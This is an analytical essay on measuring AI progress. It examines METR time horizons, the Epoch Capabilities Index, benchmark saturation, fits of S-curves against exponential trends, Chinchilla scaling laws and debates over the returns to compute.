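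Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote in May 2026 that 50% success is a low standard when generative AI's main problem is reliability. He also pointed out that the graph covers only software work, and said that much of the recent gain probably came from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check code. On that view, the graph tracks AI products and can't show that bigger language models alone will keep improving.

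METR accepts many of these limits. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do all jobs, agents do worse on messy tasks, and performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizon lengths differ greatly. It also finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% one. A 99% horizon would address Marcus's objection better, but measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

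Many of these objections affect the level of the graph more than its slope. If outside contractors take three times as long as a company's own programmers because they don't know the code, every horizon will be three times too long, but the doubling time will be correct. The slope could be wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. METR can't easily rule that out, because few of its longest tasks, which matter most for recent models, have human timings.

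### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks soon become too easy for the best AI models. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

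The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly can still be marked wrong, so some of the early low scores may have understated what models could do. But errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

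Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. The best models answered about 5% of them correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that autumn, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They say such gains came largely without bigger training runs. The exam's difficulty is also a weakness, because few people can check an answer at the edge of someone else's speciality.

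SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real problems from public software projects. After OpenAI announced o3, TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reported that the top score on the benchmark's "Verified" version had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. The company had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems had also been in frontier models' training data. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure during training raises them, so high scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret.

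People who design a new benchmark usually pick problems that current models can't solve, so scores start low. Scores can't go above 100%, so they must eventually flatten. As a result, a graph of scores on almost any successful benchmark will look like an S-curve, even if the models improve at a steady rate. A steep rise or a levelling-off in scores is therefore poor evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

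### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He converts models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compares these with agents' performance on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

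Those ratios use the same models on both sides. With the best model available on 1 September, Naam gets a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those multiples imply that the agents' 80% horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

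The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (published 18 November 2026) allow a rough check on the OpenAI half of the comparison. The table's last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to the rates above them, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
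| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. This estimate is fragile because it extends a curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the horizon would be about 24 minutes. Still, the estimate suggests that Naam has the right order of magnitude for OpenAI. His ratio for Google depends on his reading of the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

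By the same calculation, however, the horizon at 50% success more than doubled in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's recent trend. The agents became much better at sometimes completing long tasks but hardly better at reliably completing short ones. Naam's claim of slow growth fits only the result for reliability on short tasks.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose. If so, his exact ratios could change, because a small difference in the conversion can greatly change the number of hours. But some gap would remain, because METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's newer agents appear to fall short of that on OpenAI's own work.

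Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily test this because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which is also why Naam uses little of its data.

The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible, which could matter a good deal. If one task in ten were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 90% of the time. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to complete almost 89% of the possible tasks. A few impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, which might explain part of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

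A gap is also to be expected because METR's human timings come from people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's tasks belong to researchers who know their own code and experiments. An hour of work for one of those researchers might take an outsider several hours. The two kinds of horizon are therefore less comparable, and a ratio of 33 probably overstates how much worse the agents are at real work.

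OpenAI's average also combines tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement.

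In September, OpenAI said that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, its agents were still failing at about two-thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, because a system that can carry out a task may still fail at it often.

METR has also tried to compare AI with people on a real project where quality can be measured precisely. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people now spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% gain in speed.

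METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR also estimated the largest budget at which each model is better value than a person, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best of these models could therefore make small contributions to real research. The older ones couldn't contribute at all, which is a sign of fairly quick improvement.

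### Earlier announcements of a plateau

In 2022, Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and GPT-5's horizon was about sixty times GPT-4's. Marcus says that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and that later gains owe a lot to the kind of symbolic tools he favours. This is a reasonable defence of his technical argument, but anyone who took the title as a forecast for AI systems in general would have been badly wrong.

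In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic, and many articles again declared that progress had stalled. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, which beat several records on hard technical tests by more than ten percentage points. François Chollet, co-creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles and often a sceptic about scaling, called it a "genuine breakthrough".

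The journalists drew the wrong conclusion about AI as a whole, but they may have been right about pretraining. The perplexity graph that OpenAI published two years later is flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2 and another in OpenAI's next internal model. He warns that the early part of the graph may be distorted, because perplexity measures uncertainty per token and OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

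GPT-5 prompted another round of disappointment in August 2025, because many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found only a modest improvement. The ECI partly supports their view, since GPT-5 scored only 7.7 points higher than o1 had eight months earlier, a little below the usual pace. But within six months METR's estimated horizon had risen from about three and a half hours to about twelve, with the wide uncertainty already described, and a year after GPT-5 the ECI was back on or slightly above its trend.

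TIME suggests that people keep announcing plateaus partly because most people don't do graduate-level science, so they never see a model get better at it. Someone whose chatbot could already write a good email in 2023 may notice little change even while it learns to solve problems that most experts can't. Three such announcements have been mistaken, but a fourth could still be right, because a real slowdown would probably also begin with a disappointing model and reports of trouble in training.

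### A verdict on each measure

Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. The companies' internal versions of the index show signs of a further acceleration, but outsiders can't check them properly, and the public index doesn't yet clearly show this.

METR's time horizon grew faster from 2024 to early 2026 than before, though the exact doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. The 50% series can't show whether the pace changed after that, because the best models exceeded the range in which METR trusted its measurements. The November update supports continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, but doesn't yet establish a trend for tasks that need judgement.

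**Individual benchmarks.** Models have mastered hard tests quickly, including FrontierMath Tier 4 in only fourteen months. That rules out a general stall in mathematics over that period. But benchmarks are a bad way to tell steady progress from acceleration, because the tests have faults and percentage scores have limits.

OpenAI's progress on pretraining perplexity seems to have stalled for almost three years and then resumed strongly in 2026. The evidence comes from one company and a small amount of test data, so confidence in the stall should be moderate.

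**Work inside AI companies.** Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents improved quickly at tasks lasting several hours. Their reliability on short tasks seems to have improved much more slowly. Seven months of data from one company is too little to tell whether either kind of improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

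## Can the curve so far show where the top lies?

For most of the climb up an S-curve, an observer can't work out where the ceiling is. Growth slows before it stops, but the slowdown is too small to measure until the inflection point is close. Even then, the answer depends on which curve the observer fits and on the scale of measurement.

### The logistic formula

The logistic function has the formula

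h(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here h is the quantity at time t, K is its ceiling, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when h is exactly half of K. The number r is the growth rate at the very start, when the ceiling is still far off. At any later time, the proportional growth rate (the increase per month divided by the current level) is

r(1 − h/K)

At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is therefore only 10% lower than at the start. At half the ceiling, it is half its starting rate, which is roughly how American mobile phone subscriptions slowed.

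A 10% slowdown is smaller than the error in most measurements of AI progress. METR put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or roughly 20% either way. Estimates of how much a growth rate has changed are looser still. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 came with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

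More precise measurements would be of limited help, because far below the ceiling the formula is almost the same as K × exp(r(t − t0)), which is pure exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling K and moving t0 later by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged, so a low ceiling soon and a high ceiling later produce nearly the same early data.

People can therefore disagree greatly about the height of the ceiling but only modestly about when growth will slow. If one person thinks the ceiling is a thousand times higher than another does, their predicted inflection points are about ten doublings apart, or three years if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

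### Eleven months from 10% to the inflection point

Suppose a quantity is now at 10% of its ceiling and doubling every four months. Its current growth rate is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 a month. This is 90% of r, so r is about 0.193. The time until the inflection point is ln 9 / r, or 11.4 months.

| Time | Share of the ceiling | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 1% | 3.6 months |
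| Now | 10% | 4 months |
| In 4 months | 20% | 4.5 months |
| In 7 months | 30% | 5.1 months |
| In 9 months | 40% | 6 months |
| In 11 months | 50% | 7.2 months |
| In 23 months | 90% | 36 months |

Over the past year the quantity has grown about ninefold, and its doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks, which is too little to detect given METR's margins of error. At the inflection point, the quantity is five times today's level, whereas extending the four-month doubling would have predicted about seven times. Even that gap is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half of the central estimate to more than double it. Results from several models in a row would reveal the slowdown, but by then the inflection point might have passed.

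On a logistic curve, the doubling time can only lengthen. The doubling time METR measures has been shorter since 2024, so no single logistic curve fits the whole record well, possibly because a new method began its own period of growth that year. If so, the acceleration doesn't show how far that growth will go.

### A fit that put the inflection point in June 2025

METR had fitted an S-curve to its own data and reported an inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-curves to the same horizons, using 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

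Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each side measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by a fifth adds far more to the total error than missing GPT-2's few seconds by a factor of ten.

A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined the shape of the curve. On METR's older set of tasks, their horizons were 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. These points lie close to a straight line, as they would in the middle of an S-curve. But the rise from 56 to 173 minutes also equals a doubling every 165 days, which was METR's estimate of the exponential trend on those tasks since 2023. The points are too few and too uncertain to show which description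 is right.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with an explanation behind it. They treat a system's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are fitted constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and the second date was still four months away at the time. On this account, base ability was levelling off when reasoning training arrived and kept overall growth going, so progress would plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size followed.

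The long stall in OpenAI's perplexity graph fits this account, but the recovery afterwards doesn't, because a base that has passed its inflection point should not speed up again.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
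| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, as flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The simple S-curve has clearly the lowest error in the table, but it was the only curve fitted by minimising that error, which Ge and colleagues say makes the comparison unfair. They also note that all the errors are in-sample, meaning that they tested each curve on the data they had used to fit it, and that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They hadn't validated the assumption that base and reasoning multiply, and two components are a crude summary of everything that developers do. They accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and wanted mainly to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

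### Testing the fit on later models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the simple fit implies a specific maximum. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, which puts the curve at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June and implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the fit, had already reached more than 80% of that.

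Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month but was not included in the fit. Its horizon on the same tasks was 289 minutes, well above the implied ceiling, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the fit.

METR measured later models on its newer set of tasks, which makes the comparison less direct. The switch raised recent models' horizons by up to 55%, and raising the ceiling by 55% gives a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours was more than twice that, although Lee notes that its interval reached down to five hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was about three times the adjusted ceiling.

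METR's November update points the same way. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The claim is second-hand, and the tasks have changed again. But the simple fit was still wrong about the ceiling, because a 40-hour week is twelve times the original ceiling, and changes to the tasks would have to explain almost all of that difference for the fit to hold.

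The model that multiplies base and reasoning is harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's original seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026. One such doubling after GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives a horizon of just under six hours in June 2026, at the inflection point for reasoning. Both factors would then be at or past their inflection points, so each could at most double, and the horizon would have to stay below about 23 hours. It would probably stay well below that, because the base curve would already have been flattening for eighteen months.

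A working week also exceeds that limit, but only narrowly. If the new tasks inflate horizons by 55%, the limit rises to about 36 hours. The prediction of a plateau therefore looks wrong so far, though the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the simple curve. The original exponential forecast was also too low for 2026, because METR's seven-month trend was too slow.

None of this rules out a ceiling. A new S-curve fitted to today's data could put the inflection point later, and that fit might also fail, or it might be right. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models solved more of its hardest tasks.

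### Chains of S-curves

A series of S-curves can add up to a long exponential. If each new method improves a technology's performance tenfold over three years and then levels off just as the next method starts improving, five methods will raise performance 100,000-fold in fifteen years. On a logarithmic scale, this growth looks like a nearly straight line with slight waves.

The standard example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says the observation held for more than 50 years. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement in computing per dollar, a broader measure, at about 1.5 times a year for six decades, which compounds to a more than 30-billion-fold increase.

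Improving chips this much required more than one method. To print finer patterns on chips, manufacturers moved from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers and then to extreme ultraviolet light. In the mid-2000s, processors' clock speeds stopped rising much because the chips ran too hot, and designers put several processors on each chip instead.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about such chains when the curves are multiplied together and their inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the earliest inflection point, the product grows exponentially. As the curves then level off one after another, each stops contributing to the growth rate, so the product keeps rising but its growth rate falls. Once the last curve has passed its inflection point, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling and can rise only slowly.

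The theorem guarantees an end because it fixes the list of curves from the start. With real technologies, new curves can join the list. A curve fitted to AI's progress in the summer of 2024 would have left out reasoning models, because OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, that September. A forecast that the exponential will continue assumes that another curve will join the list in time.

Moore's law is not a reason to expect this in general. It is famous because its chain lasted so long, and other chains, such as the one that made airliners faster, have been short.

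### Scores that must flatten

Percentage scores have to flatten as they approach 100%, even when models improve steadily. Under METR's formula for success, if a model's time horizon doubles at a constant rate, its success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point on the day when the horizon equals that length.

The success rate that OpenAI reported for research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23% to 46%, and can double only once more. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a fairer measure of progress because they have no upper limit. They rose from about 0.30 to 0.85 in those seven months, a factor of 2.85. If they kept multiplying by 2.85 every seven months, the success rate would go from 46% to 71%, then 87%, then 95%. The gains would shrink from 25 points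 to 8 even though the agents were improving at the same pace.

A flat score on one test also doesn't show how scores on the next one will change. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013, who might have predicted the scores for 2015 but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

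METR's time horizon avoids the problem in principle, because a task can be any length, but before the November update the longest tasks took people only about 30 hours.

### The same progress on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon may reflect the same progress, even though the index's growth looks linear, at about 14 or 15 points a year, and the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every few months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon went from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is about six doublings, or one for every four points. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every three and a half months.

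In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's data and make the same point more rigorously. They gave each of 26 AI systems an ability score and each of 228 tasks a difficulty score, based only on which systems had succeeded at which tasks and how long the tasks took people. When they converted ability into minutes by treating equal steps in ability as equal multiples of time, they reproduced METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The exponential growth METR found in minutes is therefore very close to a straight line in ability. Ability has no natural unit, so neither curve is the true shape of progress.

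Multiplying a task's length by the same amount does not always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those in METR's set. The time horizon could stall while ability keeps growing at its usual pace if difficulty rises steeply for tasks of several weeks, or rise quickly with little real improvement if difficulty barely increases.

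The choice of scale can even remove an inflection point. A logistic curve in minutes has one, but its logarithm doesn't, because the logarithm is steepest at the beginning and flattens throughout. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore applies only to horizons in minutes, and on a scale like the ECI's the same curve would have been slowing since 2019. But if a method can never exceed some level of ability, that level is its ceiling whether ability is measured in minutes, points or any other unit.

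### Finding the ceiling another way

When people have located a ceiling in advance, they have usually learned it from something other than the growth curve. Dial-up modems, for example, could not send data through telephone exchanges faster than 64 kilobits per second, because the exchanges carried each call as a digital stream at that rate. For mobile phones the obvious ceiling was the population, but even this proved too low, since many countries now have more subscriptions than people.

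For AI, the equivalent would be a limit that someone has calculated or measured independently, such as the lowest error a training method can reach or the most electricity that developers can get. The limit would have to be expressed in the same terms as the capability in question. Knowing how much computing will be available in 2030 doesn't give a ceiling unless we also know how much capability it will produce. Genewein and colleagues think the resulting growth in capability could be anywhere from linear to exponential.

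Separate records for pretraining (such as OpenAI's perplexity graph), reinforcement learning and inference compute would also help, since gains from one can level off unnoticed while the others keep improving results. But records of existing methods can't show whether a new one is about to arrive. Judging that requires knowing what researchers are working on and how often such work has succeeded.

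If all this yielded a trustworthy value for K, the curve would become useful again, because early data are enough to estimate when growth towards a known ceiling will slow. With a current doubling time of four months, the inflection point is 11 months away if the ceiling is ten times today's level, 26 months away if it is a hundred times that level, and a little over six and a half years away if it is a million times that level.

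## How much improvement does more computing buy?

Pretraining is the stage of AI development where researchers have come closest to calculating a limit to improvement. They use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computing used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made these formulas famous. It reported that error fell along a power law, so multiplying the computing by a given factor always divided the error by another fixed factor. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

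Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that much later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the natural logarithm of perplexity. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because part of any text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

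### A hundred times the computing

The team tested its results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 0.25 above E.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chinchilla therefore took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times as much compute, and its loss would be about 0.12 above E. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

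These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, used the colours of the dots in a published graph to recover the loss values for 240 of the results, and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters at this scale, and a lead author later confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. The error margins were also far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

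| | Original constants | Revised constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with about 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under both the original and revised constants, a hundredfold increase in computing removes about half of the removable error, but the estimates of how much removable error there is differ. With the original constants, a hundred times the computing would bring the loss to 1.81, just below the minimum possible loss under the revised constants. The correction therefore raised the estimated minimum by as much as a hundredfold increase in computing was predicted to lower the loss.

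E is therefore a poor substitute for an independently measured limit. Researchers estimate it by extending the same curve whose limit they want to find, and even the revised estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the estimated gap of 0.07 between the bigger model and the floor. E also applies only to a particular mixture of text, split into tokens in a particular way.

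The form of the formula is also still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining size and data. On one large set of training runs, its errors were about a third as large as the older formula's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half as large when predicting the effect of more data. But it was hardly better on the most distant predictions (an error of 2.32 against 2.46), which matter most for finding a ceiling.

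### From lower loss to greater ability

With the original constants, a hundred times the computing lowers perplexity only from about 6.9 to 6.1. But loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with intelligence. Getting better at predicting "of" after "because", for example, doesn't make a model more intelligent. If most of the improvement falls on the few tokens that depend on reasoning, the model becomes much more capable even though the average hardly changes.

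Long tasks magnify small improvements in a model. Suppose that one token in ten is a reasoning step, and that a model's chance of getting such a step right rises from 90% to 99%. The average loss falls by less than 0.01, but the chance of a fully correct solution to a problem that takes 50 steps in a row rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. Actual gains are less abrupt because real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes.

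Chinchilla itself is a mild example. DeepMind had earlier used the same amount of computing to train Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less data. According to the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and beat Gopher by more than seven points.

The formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that are often confused. The weak claim, which an experiment could prove wrong, is that error falls as a power law of computing. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities will appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that no experiment could refute the strong claim, because it doesn't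 specify which abilities will appear or when.

A weakness of forecasts based on scaling laws is that a company can have good reason to expect its next model to reach a certain loss and still not know whether the model will be able to run a laboratory. The company can look at how earlier models' abilities changed as their loss fell, but then its forecast relies on that trend as well as on the scaling law.

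### Are these returns good or bad?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks people have misread the scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the graphs from 2020 have logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes slow progress look like steady progress towards zero error. On one of them, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much computing.

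If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. Ord also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most other fields, he says, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring at least a noticeable improvement, and if they needed such increases, they would think something was going badly.

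Ord told 80,000 Hours that the companies had halved the error once, that halving it again would take another millionfold increase in computing, and that after that it was "probably" game over.

His figures are right, but they depend heavily on measuring total loss, which includes E, the part no model could remove. On Hoffmann's formula, even one more halving from Chinchilla's 1.94 is impossible, because half of 1.94 is far below E. This limit comes more from the unpredictability of human writing than from any failure of scaling. Halving only the removable error takes a hundredfold increase in computing, which corresponds to a power between 6 and 7. That is still steep, but much less than a millionfold increase.

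METR's time horizon has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019, while the computing used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Ord uses. By this measure, ability has grown almost in proportion to training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, formalise this link in a model that assumes investment in computing also drives progress in algorithms. Because the horizon and computing have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so slower growth in computing would also slow growth in the horizon.

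But we shouldn't attribute all of the horizon's growth to computing, because developers' methods improved over the same years, which Ord estimates at about threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues handle this by assuming that better algorithms ultimately come from more computing, so their result depends on that assumption being right. Still, the comparison shows that loss can fall very slowly while something people care about grows very fast.

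Ord largely accepts this. He calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and says that AI's effects on the world may grow much faster than the technical measures do. He also sensibly explains why companies pursued such bad returns. In 2020, the largest training runs were so cheap that a rich company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger, and a system that could do much of the world's work would repay almost any cost. Such a company cares whether the next model earns more than it costs, and can ignore how much more it costs than the last one. This approach works until the company runs out of money, chips, electricity or data.

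### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a different case against scaling in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She argues that the relationship between computing and performance is becoming less reliable, and that smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, with only 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B, easily outperforms it.

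She also looked at two years of results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over that period, a growing number of larger models scored below the best model of the time with up to 13 billion parameters. She attributes the change to cleaner training data and better techniques, such as training models on examples of people giving instructions. An older example shows how much the hardware needed for a task can fall. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a neural network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

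Hooker takes the argument further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to a summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, she argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pretraining, and that many abilities improve irregularly as models grow. She expects future progress to come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can adjust as they train, and better ways for people to work with AI. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, quotes her as calling results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent". The investor concludes that she is either early to a great insight or about to be proved wrong very publicly, and notes that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into chips on the opposite assumption.

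Her cases show that adding computing isn't the only way to get a better model. But most of them compare a newer small model with an older large one, so they don't show that adding computing has stopped working. Testing whether size still helps would require training a large model with the same up-to-date data and techniques as the small one.

A model's size is also a poor guide to how much computing went into it. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same computing budget, as the scaling formula predicts. Developers have since gone much further, training smaller models on far more text than Hoffmann's team recommended. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that running a model became a large part of its total cost once millions of people started using chatbots. A smaller model is cheaper to run, which makes the extra training worthwhile.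 Llama 3 70B took more computing to train than Llama 2 70B, although the two are the same size.

Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones. In this technique, called distillation, a strong model writes out good answers or reasoning and the small model learns to imitate them. Hooker counts distillation among the techniques behind the success of small models, but it requires a strong model that somebody has already paid to train, so some of the progress she describes as an alternative to scaling depends on scaling.

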